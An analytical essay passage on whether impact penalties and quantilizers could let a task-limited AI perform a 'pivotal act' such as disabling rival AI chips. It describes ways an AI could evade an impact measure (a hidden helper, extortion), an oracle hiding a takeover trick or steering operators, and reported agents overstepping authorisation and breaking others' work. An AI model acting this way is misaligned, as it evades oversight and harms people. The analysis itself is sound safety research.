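Turner accepts that his approach probably rules out an AI that secures the future single-handedly. Stopping hostile superintelligences takes power, and a penalty on gaining power holds back good AIs as well as bad ones. Under this argument, the act is high-impact because of the power it requires, whereas under the distance argument it is high-impact because the future turns out differently. The power argument would therefore not apply to an act that needed little power. In the AXRP interview, Turner is also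 pessimistic about such ambitious uses of the method, and doubts that there is a clean way to stop an AI from seeking power while it tries to maximise a goal.

### Exempting the change people asked for

Most existing impact penalties count the change the AI was told to make as well as its side effects, though defenders of low-impact AI can argue that only side effects should count. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Their penalty covers the broken eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs it, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase would not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. To permit a pivotal act this way, the penalty would have to be weak enough for the reward to outweigh it even when the change is immense.

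Arbital uses examples to try to separate low-impact from high-impact consequences. Those that should count as low-impact include patients noticing that their cancer is gone, hospitals losing income and the population growing. They also include a lower chance that a hostile AI consumes the galaxies, if a task-limited AI has done something clever to prevent it. The high-impact examples include radiation released from a nuclear plant that the AI was told to shut down, and pink paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves and eat bystanders.

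If Arbital's classification is right, a pivotal act can be low-impact however much it changes the future, but it is hard to find a rule that classifies acts this way. A designer could exempt every consequence of completing the task. That would exempt the healthier patients and the safer galaxies, but also the spread of the painting machines, which is a consequence of painting the cars. A rule that exempts only harmless consequences would not exempt the machines' spread, but the AI would have to know what people consider harmful, and low impact was attractive because it seemed to avoid the need to teach an AI human values.

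A more promising rule, much like Yudkowsky's 2022 rule, exempts consequences that come with most ways of doing the task. Almost any method of painting cars pink makes people notice the colour, but very few methods produce self-copying machines. However, if most ways of shutting down the nuclear plant released some radiation, the rule would exempt that radiation, even though people would still want the AI to release as little as possible. The problem is worse for a pivotal act. Almost any way of disabling the world's AI chips would lower the risk from hostile AI, but it might also cut off hospitals that use those chips, and the rule would exempt both effects.

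On AXRP, Filan suggests another distinction, crediting a conversation with Krakovna. The AI would undo the effects of steps toward its goal, such as opening a door, but not the effects of reaching the goal, such as curing cancer. An AI that had borrowed a power station to disable its rivals' chips would return the power station and leave the chips disabled. Turner thinks this could work for practical purposes but would probably become messy in general, with unusual cases an AI could exploit.

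People could also approve the consequences themselves. The AI would list the predicted effects of its plan in order of size, and the operators would mark those they accept. Suppose ten reviewers can each make 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day. Together they would check 440 effects, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked thousandth if the AI acted that evening. For a single pivotal act, they could spend a week and check about 3,000 effects, though they would still have to recognise the dangerous one.

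An AI could learn from people which changes matter, and this might require less than learning all their values. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. Enemies can agree that an invasion is a major event, for example. But this agreement only helps the AI measure impact. To exempt stopping every other AI project from its limit on impact, the AI must also know that the change is welcome, and the owners of those projects would presumably disagree.

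### What experiments have tested

The early experiments used tasks with tiny effects. In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, in games of at most 20 steps. In most of the gridworlds, the program earned 1 point for reaching a goal square. The researchers also kept a score that the program couldn't see, and subtracted 2 points from it if the program caused a side effect, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects, even though the goals had no special connection to them.

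*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. It concluded that impact measures needed more work before they could handle environments this large. Turner and colleagues reported progress the following year using a single auxiliary goal. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, their program earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of a program without a penalty. A program with a simple penalty on distance from the starting state usually earned nothing. The method did less well in other tasks, removing only about a quarter of the side effects in one. When the researchers increased λ far enough, the program stopped moving.

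*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since tested a similar penalty on language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each possible move for matters such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between those scores and the scores of the safest available move, and its weight rose after violations and fell after safe moves. In one game, the model committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% without the penalty and 12.7% with a target rate of 15%, without lowering the average reward. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the average reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5. In a similar test on code patches, the penalty also kept the rate of deliberately unsafe patches close to its target.

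This method replaces the AI's abilities with other models' judgments, so it relies on some knowledge of human values. It also controls an average over many actions, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. That is a serious limitation for an act that an AI would perform only once.

Current agents often cause the kind of side effects that a penalty is meant to prevent. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had AI agents work on separate tasks in shared software. When the reviewer who normally approved changes was unavailable, agents edited their own files as favours to one another, and some of these edits broke the work of an absent team. Across four models, agents did this in 58.8% of runs on the researchers' own benchmark. On tasks built so that a favour could do damage, 43.7% of completed favours harmed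 the absent team, although a safe alternative was always available.

Side effects also occur in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised side effects, such as contacting the wrong person, in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 leading models, they occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs on tasks with ambiguous instructions. The benchmark didn't test a penalty for side effects, but its results suggest that an AI is more likely to overstep when its instructions are ambiguous.

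None of these experiments set a task whose intended effect was large. The nearest case arose by accident in the 2019 gridworlds, where reaching the goal square ended the game and left the program unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues had scaled the penalty so that losing all these abilities subtracted exactly λ from the score, which made the score for completing the task 1 − λ. At their standard setting of 0.67, the program still gained 0.33 by finishing. With λ above 1, it never finished, because the penalty for completing the task itself exceeded the reward.

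## Can the limit be loose enough for a pivotal act and still block a catastrophe?

If a heavy impact penalty stops the AI from performing a pivotal act, the operators can lighten it until the act's value outweighs the penalty. But this also makes other large plans more attractive, including catastrophic ones. Even with a good impact measure, there may be no setting that permits the act and still blocks a catastrophe. This depends largely on the gap in impact between the act and the smallest catastrophe, which may be narrow for something as large as a pivotal act.

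### Setting the impact allowance

Turner has worked out what happens when an AI picks the plan with the highest value of:

utility − impact / R

Utility is the plan's score at the task, from 0 to 1. R is the impact allowance, which sets how much impact the AI may trade for success. (In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, R stood for impact, and the allowance corresponds to 1/μ.) When R is very small, the penalty for even a slight impact outweighs any possible gain in utility, so the AI chooses the plan with the least impact, which is normally to do nothing.

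As R grows, plans with more impact become worthwhile. If plan B has both higher utility and higher impact than plan A, the AI prefers B when:

R > (impact of B − impact of A) / (utility of B − utility of A)

Turner illustrates this with odd jobs, where dollars stand for utility and hours for impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. Someone who values an hour at $10 does better to mow the lawn. Although the newspaper round averages $11.25 an hour, its three extra hours bring in only $25 more, or about $8.33 an hour. The AI likewise judges a larger plan by what it adds to the plan it would otherwise choose. As R rises, each switch to a larger plan adds less utility per unit of extra impact than the one before.

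When R is very large, the penalty is close to zero and the AI becomes an ordinary maximizer, which picks the highest-scoring plan whatever its impact. This is dangerous because the score is only a rough description of what the operators want. If an AI ordered to stop rival projects scored each plan by the chance that no rival AI exists ten years later, a plan that killed everyone would score almost 1.

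The operators can't know the right R in advance. Turner suggests they start very low, at about the impact of making one paperclip, and raise R slowly until the AI's plan is good enough.

### A margin between the act and a catastrophe

Raising R slowly is safe only if the AI settles on a reasonable plan well before a catastrophe becomes its best option. Turner describes this gap with a safety margin, α. If the AI is sure to have found a reasonable plan by the time R reaches some value, no catastrophe can win until R is at least 1 + α times that value. He proves that the AI has this margin whenever:

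(impact of the smallest catastrophe) / (impact of the largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (utility of the best reasonable plan − utility of the worst reasonable plan)

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the utilities of reasonable plans differ by 0.3. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, the condition holds for α = 2.

If the largest reasonable plan has an impact of 1, the smallest catastrophe has an impact of 10. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1, and doing nothing scores at least 0, so a catastrophe can't outscore doing nothing until R exceeds 10. The best reasonable plan beats every plan that scores below the reasonable range once R exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so the operators will have a good enough plan by then and could triple that setting without danger.

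To apply the condition, the operators need only a lower bound on the ratio of impacts and an idea of how much the utilities of reasonable plans differ. They don't have to list every possible plan or know how badly the AI's score overrates a catastrophe. Turner concedes that they would still be estimating the bound and the differences in utility informally.

A pivotal act makes the ratio much less favourable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest catastrophe has only 1.5 times the impact of the pivotal plan, and the utilities again differ by 0.3. Then 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is less than 1, so the condition guarantees no margin. A catastrophe might win as soon as R exceeds 1.5, but a reasonable plan is certain to win only when R reaches about 3.3. With this difference in utility, the ratio would have to be above 3.3 to guarantee any margin.

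Turner's condition is sufficient for the AI to be safe, but not necessary. In the table below, the pivotal plan has an impact of 1, and the only catastrophe has an impact of 1.5 and a utility of 1. The two rows differ only in the pivotal plan's utility.

| Utility of the pivotal plan | R at which the pivotal plan beats doing nothing | R at which the catastrophe beats doing nothing | R at which the catastrophe beats the pivotal plan | What the AI chooses as R rises |
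|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5 | Nothing, then the pivotal plan, then the catastrophe |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Nothing, then the catastrophe |

If the pivotal plan scores 0.9, a wide range of settings for the limit produces the pivotal act. If it scores 0.6, no setting does, and the AI goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe as the operators loosen the limit. The outcome depends on the catastrophe's score relative to the pivotal act's, which is what the operators are least likely to know.

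A hard ceiling would work in both cases. The AI would pick the highest-scoring plan whose impact is no more than the ceiling, R, so any R from 1 up to just below 1.5 gives the pivotal plan. Turner generally prefers the penalty, partly because it tends to put catastrophes further away. A ceiling also gives the AI almost no reason to have less impact than the ceiling allows. With a ratio of 1.5, the operators would have to place the ceiling precisely, using a measure that might be off by more than 50%.

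Raising the allowance, R, in small steps could also take a long time. If a pivotal act has a trillion times the impact of making a paperclip, operators who triple R each time need 26 increases, and operators who raise it by half need 69. If they let the AI act at each setting, some of its actions might fall short of a pivotal act and only warn rivals. The operators could inspect the AI's plans instead, but they would have to recognise a bad one. Rivals may also be less patient. Turner's list of possible reasons for pessimism about impact measures includes the worry that the first developer to set the allowance too high, or to drop the penalty, causes a catastrophe for everyone.

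Nobody has measured the ratio for a real pivotal act, and it would depend on the impact measure. If the measure excluded the change people asked for, the act might count as small and the ratio could be very large. Existing measures can't reliably exclude that change, and Taylor (2016) expects the problem to be especially serious for large-scale goals such as curing cancer.

### Picking at random from the better plans

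Designers could also limit how hard the AI searches, instead of penalizing it for impact. Taylor's quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person is to take it. The AI ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one of these at random, favouring those that are more likely in the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions people might take.

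This limits the harm from costs that the designers forgot to include. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key property: the AI never chooses an action with more than 1/q times its base probability. Multiplying each action's probability by its hidden cost and adding up the results gives:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

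*New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are, as long as they aren't negative. Quantilizing is the best of the strategies that limit costs in this way.

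This protection is useful for ordinary tasks. If a random action from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance.

But people almost never perform pivotal acts. Suppose that one action in a billion in the base distribution would accomplish one, and the operators want the AI to succeed half the time. Successful actions must then make up half of those the AI keeps, so q can be no more than two in a billion. The bound is then at least 500 million times the base distribution's one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, or 500. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound offers no protection.

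The quantilizer can guarantee a risk below 1% only if catastrophes are rarer than one in 50 billion in the base distribution, which is 50 times rarer than successful pivotal acts. This is much like the problem with Turner's condition, which requires catastrophes to have far more impact than the pivotal act. The real risk could be well below the bound if most catastrophes score too low to be in the top fraction. But a catastrophe that also eliminates every rival AI would probably score well.

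A different base distribution might help. The designers could use plans written by experts who were asked how to stop rival projects. These would include far more potential pivotal acts than everyday behaviour does, but probably also more dangerous plans. Taylor says the main difficulty with quantilizers is that the base distribution must be safe to sample from at random, while its top 1% must also be likely to solve the task. MIRI mentions a variant with "targeted impact", which would keep impact low only in a chosen domain. This fits a pivotal act better, but people would have to specify the domain that needs protecting.

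Splitting the act into stages does not avoid the problem. If the AI quantilizes nine successive decisions with q = 0.1 each time, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to a billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Carey also found that the guarantee holds only if an action's hidden benefits are bounded. Otherwise the base distribution might look safe on average only because a few actions have enormous unnoticed benefits that make up for the serious unnoticed harms of others. A quantilizer might then drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. This seems to be the case for a pivotal act, since it could affect everyone who ever lives, but an AI that purely imitated people would almost never perform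 one.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three small simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and hop forward, but its explicit reward was for leaning forward. A program that maximized this reward made the robot lean over and fall. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of 3,835 human-controlled runs did substantially better than one that imitated all of them. In the other two tasks, a simulated car and a pinball game, the quantilizers beat the maximizer but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. These results support the method for tasks that people can already demonstrate. The top 1% of the robot data contained only about 38 runs, and a one-in-a-billion success would almost certainly not have appeared in the data.

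Operators would also be tempted to lower q too far. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that lowering it seems to improve performance, while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer would be a bizarre action, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it. That is reassuring when q is 0.1, but much less so when q is two in a billion, because the AI may then be choosing almost entirely among bizarre actions.

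LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a newsletter discussion at the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AIs considers it an open problem how to train one.

### Do catastrophes have more impact than good outcomes?

Turner's condition assumes that catastrophes have more impact than the plans people want. Researchers debated this assumption in 2018, after Turner published a list of requirements for an impact measure, including that it work with any goal and not depend on human values.

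The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that Turner's list of requirements didn't include the AI being useful. Suppose utility can't exceed 1, and the penalty is 2 for every plan except doing nothing. The AI will never do anything, yet Shah thought this penalty met nearly all of the requirements. He proposed adding that the measure should rule out every extinction scenario by itself while still allowing most of what people already used AI for, which is far less than it would have to allow for a pivotal act.

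Shah's general view was that at least one of three things must be true: "impact" depends on human values, a limit on it will miss some catastrophe, or the limit will stop the AI from doing anything useful. The pair discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. If people had cared enough about never losing to a machine, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, although it changed very little physically. Shah suspected that people in that world would have found arguments for calling it high-impact.

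Turner wondered whether anything could count as evidence against this criticism. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, meaning impact measured without reference to human values. He hadn't seen one but allowed that one might exist. He also denied that his own measure made the AI useless, arguing that it ruled out only certain methods and that nobody had named a goal the AI couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. This defense is weaker for a pivotal act, which by Turner's own account probably takes more power than his measure allows.

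Other participants tried to find the kind of example Turner wanted. One critic imagined an AI that creates a hidden helper whose only purpose is to keep the measured impact at zero. The helper could take over distant stars, replacing any resources whose loss would raise the measured impact. Turner answered that creating the helper would change the AI's ability to achieve other goals, and that his measure counts such changes. The critic replied that the helper could cancel those changes too. Turner also had a separate safeguard, a check for actions that help to get around the penalty but wouldn't help an AI that simply pursued its goal. The critic thought a helper that was also slightly useful for the task might pass this check, and Turner acknowledged that parts of the check were unfinished.

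Another commenter asked whether extortion might sometimes be the lowest-impact way to reach a goal. This is a concern for an AI ordered to stop its rivals, because a threat that everyone obeys may change very little physically. A limit on impact could therefore lead the AI to choose extortion over sabotage.

Christiano raised a more basic doubt. He wanted AI to help people through a difficult period by negotiating and enforcing agreements, improving institutions and building better-aligned AI, all of which would change the world a great deal. In the bad outcome he considered most likely, AI makes the world change faster and become more complex, and people slowly lose the ability to understand or steer it. He asked in what sense this outcome involves more objective impact than the help he wanted. If it doesn't, the ratio in Turner's condition could be 1 or less, and operators who raised the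 allowance in search of a pivotal act might allow a catastrophe first.

Christiano saw a use for low impact in one situation, where people could already build an AI that would transform the world but had all agreed not to. The main danger then would be doing it by accident. He thought this situation quite unlikely. It is also nearly the opposite of the one that calls for a pivotal act, in which some developers refuse to hold back.

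Turner replied that a good limit would keep each AI from pushing the world very far in any direction and from suddenly gaining a lot of power. This could slow events down even if it didn't make them go well. That is a reasonable case for limiting many ordinary AIs, but it doesn't help with an AI that has to make one very large change.

Krakovna cared less than Turner about keeping human values out of the measure. An AI might, for example, learn which changes matter from how people have arranged the world. She mainly worried that a measure without any information about human values would mostly track things like the positions of air molecules. She also pointed out that if the AI was not penalized for effects that are hard to predict, it might cause them deliberately.

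Turner later moved some way towards his critics. By 2020 he no longer endorsed his original list of criteria for impact measures. He thought Shah's three were about right: a measure should not depend on human values, should prevent catastrophes, and should leave the AI useful. Shah had expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two. The doubts about power-seeking that Turner raised on AXRP went further, because they concerned the agents themselves as well as how to measure their impact.

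One commenter in a later discussion guessed, with low confidence, that an impact measure can have at most two of three features: allowing large effects, needing no built-in description of the world, and assuming little about human values. A pivotal act requires large effects, so if the guess is right, the AI's designers would have to build in a description of the world or assume more about human values.

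## Which acts have been proposed, and how small could they be?

The amount of impact a limit must allow depends on which act the operators choose. The proposed acts range from destroying hardware in every country to running some software in a single building. Several would change very little at first, which suits a low-impact AI, but these mostly leave the decisive work to the people who use the result. The task must also be bounded, as Yudkowsky requires, and few candidates are clearly both bounded and pivotal.

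### Disabling the chips

The best-known candidate is Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU in the world. In the version he used in 2021, the AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air and melt only GPUs. The AI would have to invent a new manufacturing technology, and its machines would have to recognise GPUs in homes, hospitals and data centres without damaging anything around them. The AI couldn't practise, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

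Yudkowsky does not advocate this example. He chose it partly because he expects any real pivotal act to be just as far outside what politicians are willing to discuss. He wrote that he had another act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he didn't describe it, so his claim that the GPU example only mildly overestimates the power needed is hard to check.

The task also has no natural end. Factories can make more GPUs after the machines melt today's, so the AI would have to leave the machines running indefinitely to melt the new ones. With a timer, factories could start replacing the GPUs once the machines shut off. Critics add that developers could eventually run AI on other kinds of hardware.

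Destroying all GPUs would also disable everything else that depends on them, which is a side effect unless the order itself was to destroy all GPUs. A smaller version would destroy only clusters of more than four GPUs, which would do much less harm because it would spare most personal computers. The AI would have to be almost as capable, though, because it would still need to find every such cluster and disable it against the owner's wishes.

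Sabotage by more ordinary means seems unlikely to be thorough enough. One sceptic cites an estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed about 10% of the country's uranium centrifuges. Damage on that scale can be enough to delay a programme, but a pivotal act has to stop every capable rival.

Arbital says a limited AI could prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with "acceptable" collateral damage, but it doesn't say how. Proposals for a worldwide "AI immune system" have a similar aim but divide the work among many parties. People disagree widely about how much damage is acceptable. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would take an AI that could do a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought everyone would otherwise die.

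### Running researchers at high speed

In Arbital's example of fifty scanned researchers, the AI must invent a brain scanner and a way to run the scans accurately on computers. Arbital adds that the AI should do this without modeling human minds in much detail or simulating whole brains as test cases. This is demanding because the AI would have to get the simulation right without testing it on a complete brain.

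If rivals were three months behind, researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would have about 2,500 years. The act might therefore still work with a much smaller speedup. At 100 times normal speed they would have 25 years, though at 10 times only two and a half.

These figures apply only to thinking. A month-long training run on ordinary computers would still take a month, which would feel like more than 800 years to the fastest researchers. The speed would help most if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem, and much less if progress depends on experiments with large AIs.

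The AI's task ends once the researchers are running, and all the equipment might fit in one building, so the total impact is small at first. But it can't stay small if the act succeeds. One supporter suggests running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who would track AI projects around the world and intervene before any became dangerous. This would probably destroy less property than melting GPUs. People would choose the interventions, though, so a limit on the AI's own impact would not restrain them.

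A common objection is that a computer that could run human minds at this speed could also run superhuman AIs, so the dangerous moment would already have arrived. One defender replied that a limited AI could design the faster computers as well, and that neuroscience was probably the harder part. But they also called the scenario "kind of silly", because it assumed one laboratory had a massive lead over the others. Leads are now measured in months, so that criticism looks right.

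The scans themselves are dangerous. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophes include a very detailed brain scan that reveals how the cortex and cerebellum work, which quickly leads to an AI without human values. A leak from the project could therefore cause the disaster the project was meant to prevent. An impact penalty might not help, since the scans are what the operators asked for.

### Making people smarter

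Arbital counts enhancing human intelligence as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people would be qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. A very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points but works unreliably on people who are already very smart would not count. A widely used gene therapy that brought everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 would be a borderline case.

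The gene therapy would alter about nine-tenths of humanity, because IQ tests are scaled so that only about 9% of people score above 120, and it would transform schools, jobs and politics. Yet Arbital ranks it below a treatment that might change only a small group, presumably because solving a hard research problem depends on what the best researchers can do, and the therapy would leave them as they are. This is encouraging for supporters of low-impact AI because it means the act with less total impact can be the more pivotal one.

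Such a treatment would require an AI with a deep understanding of genetics or the brain, but the AI would not have to act against anyone's will. Patients could consent, doctors could test the treatment on a few people first, and the AI's task would end when it delivered a working treatment.

The main weakness of enhancing human intelligence is that it is slow. Enhanced embryos would need about two decades to become researchers, and even a treatment for adults would need careful trials. Rivals who are months behind would not wait. Smarter people might also choose to build powerful AI faster instead of making it safer. Enhancement therefore seems useful mainly if something else has already slowed the race.

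### Designing nanotechnology

Arbital's list includes molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, only if it gives the operators a direct route to another act on the list, such as enhancing intelligence or stopping hostile AIs.

If the AI only has to produce a design, its task has a clear end, and people can study the design before they build anything. The total impact then depends on what they build. But under attainable utility preservation, even an unused design could count as high-impact, because an AI that could get such machines built would be much better able to achieve almost any goal.

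Supporters like this candidate because the AI could think mainly about physics and chemistry. They point to decades of work, including Eric Drexler's books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*, as evidence that such machines are possible. A critic asks how anyone knows that the particular technologies needed for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds, and this evidence doesn't answer that question. Designing a machine that moves atoms may require no psychology, but the designer of a brain scanner has to know what matters for thought so that the scanner preserves it.

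### Solving alignment faster than people can

Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo discussed another candidate in 2021. The AI would make faster progress than people on the full alignment problem, which includes aligning AIs far more powerful than any limited system.

Its output would be text, so the act could have almost no direct physical effect. But more than any other candidate, it probably requires the kind of thinking that designers of limited AIs most want to avoid. The AI would have to reason about how other AIs pursue goals, how they might deceive people and what people want. It could hardly do this without thinking about human minds, so the principle of minimality counts against the act.

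The operators would also have to judge the answer. In the dialogue behind Arbital's proof-only oracle, one speaker worries that an AI allowed to propose a framework for a safe AI could hide a trick in the framework that later lets the first AI take over. A formal proof wouldn't necessarily expose the trick, because the theorem might leave out something important.

The task "make progress on alignment" has no clear end, although "produce a design that passes these tests" might have one. Even a correct solution would not stop a developer who ignored it. It would be pivotal if every developer adopted it, or if the operators used it to build an AI that could stop other developers. In the second case, the operators would still have to choose one of the other proposed acts.

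### The strawberry benchmark

Yudkowsky's challenge, to have an AI copy a strawberry cell by cell and then do nothing else, is a way to gauge how much power and control these acts would need. If the AI makes the copy as asked, its developers can direct a very capable system. If it then stops, they can also limit what it does.

One supporter of pivotal acts thinks the most promising ones are about as hard as the strawberry task, and hard in the same way. The supporter estimates that humanity would have at least a 10% chance of surviving and flourishing if developers had a reliable method for that task, though the developers would still have to carry out the pivotal act itself.

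The AI needs materials and electricity, so "nothing else" can't mean that no other atoms move. Supporters suggest that people could put everything it needs in a room, or even a football stadium, and require it not to steer the world outside. This gives the limit on side effects a physical boundary, which would be impossible for an AI that had to disable other people's chips.

The strawberry benchmark may be harder than a real pivotal act. One critic notes that more than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that cared about people would not copy a strawberry and then do nothing more. This objection is weaker for a task-limited AI, which isn't supposed to act on its own concern for humanity. The same critic doubts that training would produce a sophisticated mind that stops after one strawberry, because the habits of thought that led it to make the first would lead it to make more. This second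 objection applies to any bounded task, including a pivotal act.

Another commenter prefers a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee, since people could easily see whether it had affected anything outside. But a much weaker AI could pass, and so could a person operating the robot by remote control, so passing is little evidence that developers could control a very powerful AI.

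People also disagree about how much intelligence the strawberry task requires. Someone who thinks it needs millions of small facts about how cells grow, rather than great insight, guesses that a thousand people could do it in a hundred years. An opponent suspects that even the simplest route involves nanotechnology, because tiny differences between growing cells would multiply unless something kept correcting them. If patient laboratory work is enough, many weaker AIs might manage the task together, and it would be poorer evidence that such feats need one dangerously powerful mind. But it would be hard to fit 100,000 person-years of work into a lead of a few months.

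Nobody would try to stop the AI from copying a strawberry, whereas the owners of rival projects would resist being shut down. Painting all the world's cars pink is a better test of working in the open among people who may object, but it requires no new science. Disabling the world's AI chips would require both new science and working in the open among people who may object.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

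The proof-only oracle is at the other extreme. Arbital uses it as an example of an AI that is safe but not pivotal. In the dialogue behind it, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still influence the world. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, hides its hardware from it and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that even a choice between two policies could steer people towards a hostile AI.

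In the end, only a checker's verdict is released, which is 1 if the AI has supplied a valid proof of the chosen theorem and 0 if it hasn't. Nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe, but calls it useless. He expects it would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own work on alignment only perhaps a month ahead, because most of the difficulty there is in thinking of the right theorems.

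*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism, tries to make such an oracle more useful. It relies on interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier uses random choices that the prover can't see, so a prover that lies will almost certainly be caught. A theorem from complexity theory states how much the verifier can check in this way:

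IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient verifier can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. The two classes are the same, so the verifier can confirm answers to problems it could not solve alone.

Yes-or-no answers can also add up to a complete design:

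1. People write a mathematical specification of what they want.
2. They ask whether any design shorter than some number of bits meets it, and change the number until they know the length of the shortest one.
3. They ask whether a design of that length begins with 0. If it does, they keep the 0, and otherwise they write down a 1. They then ask about the next bit in the same way.

If the operators know that the design has at most about a million bits, they need about 20 questions to find its length and up to a million more to find the design. Each question has only one correct answer, so the AI can't substitute a design it prefers.

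The post suggests that an oracle like this could find proofs, write software to order and help improve AI, but that none of these uses would be pivotal by itself. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal if people could write the specification, which would be hard. The shortest design that meets an incomplete specification could be dangerous by accident, even though the AI has no freedom to add a hidden danger on purpose.

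The AI can also withhold an answer, and people may be unable to tell whether it won't solve a problem or can't. If the operators ask 20 questions it can answer, it could choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers and non-answers, and so steer them towards a particular plan. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The operators could commit in advance to which question they will ask after each result, but then they would need to know most of the route to a pivotal act before they started.

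### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

In the dialogue, Alice suggests asking the oracle about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. His question stopped being hypothetical in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

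Mathematicians checked the proof in a way that resembles Alice's final design. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

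People could therefore establish that the proof was correct without understanding it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors. But his 265-page draft explanation rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude published a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed his checks.

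The episode is good evidence that an AI can contribute extraordinary work to a bounded task when a machine can recognise success. It also supports Arbital's judgment that proving the hypothesis is not pivotal, since the proof didn't take chips or knowledge away from any careless developer. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* predicted that public knowledge of such abilities would attract more investment in AI, so the proof may even have sped up the race. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

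Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. The two exchanged ideas throughout. Alice's design closes off that kind of open channel, so the success doesn't show what a sealed oracle could achieve.

Mathematicians had also agreed on the exact statement long before Claude existed. No library contains a vetted statement of "stop every dangerous AI project without unacceptable harm", and no program could check the result before the AI acted. A mathematician can also test an idea on a computer, whereas the strawberry task involves waiting for cells to grow and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

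In an earlier attempt, Claude went slightly beyond its task. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a different result along the way. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The result was useful and harmless, partly because a theorem has no effect until somebody uses it, whereas an unexpected by-product of a physical task could do damage before anyone checked it.

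### Comparing the candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgments, made on the assumption that the AI does what its operators ordered. Harm to anything other than dangerous AI projects counts as a side effect.

| Candidate | Capability needed | Total impact | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling all advanced AI chips | Very high: new machines that work safely in every country | Very large and immediate | Loss of everything else that runs on the chips |
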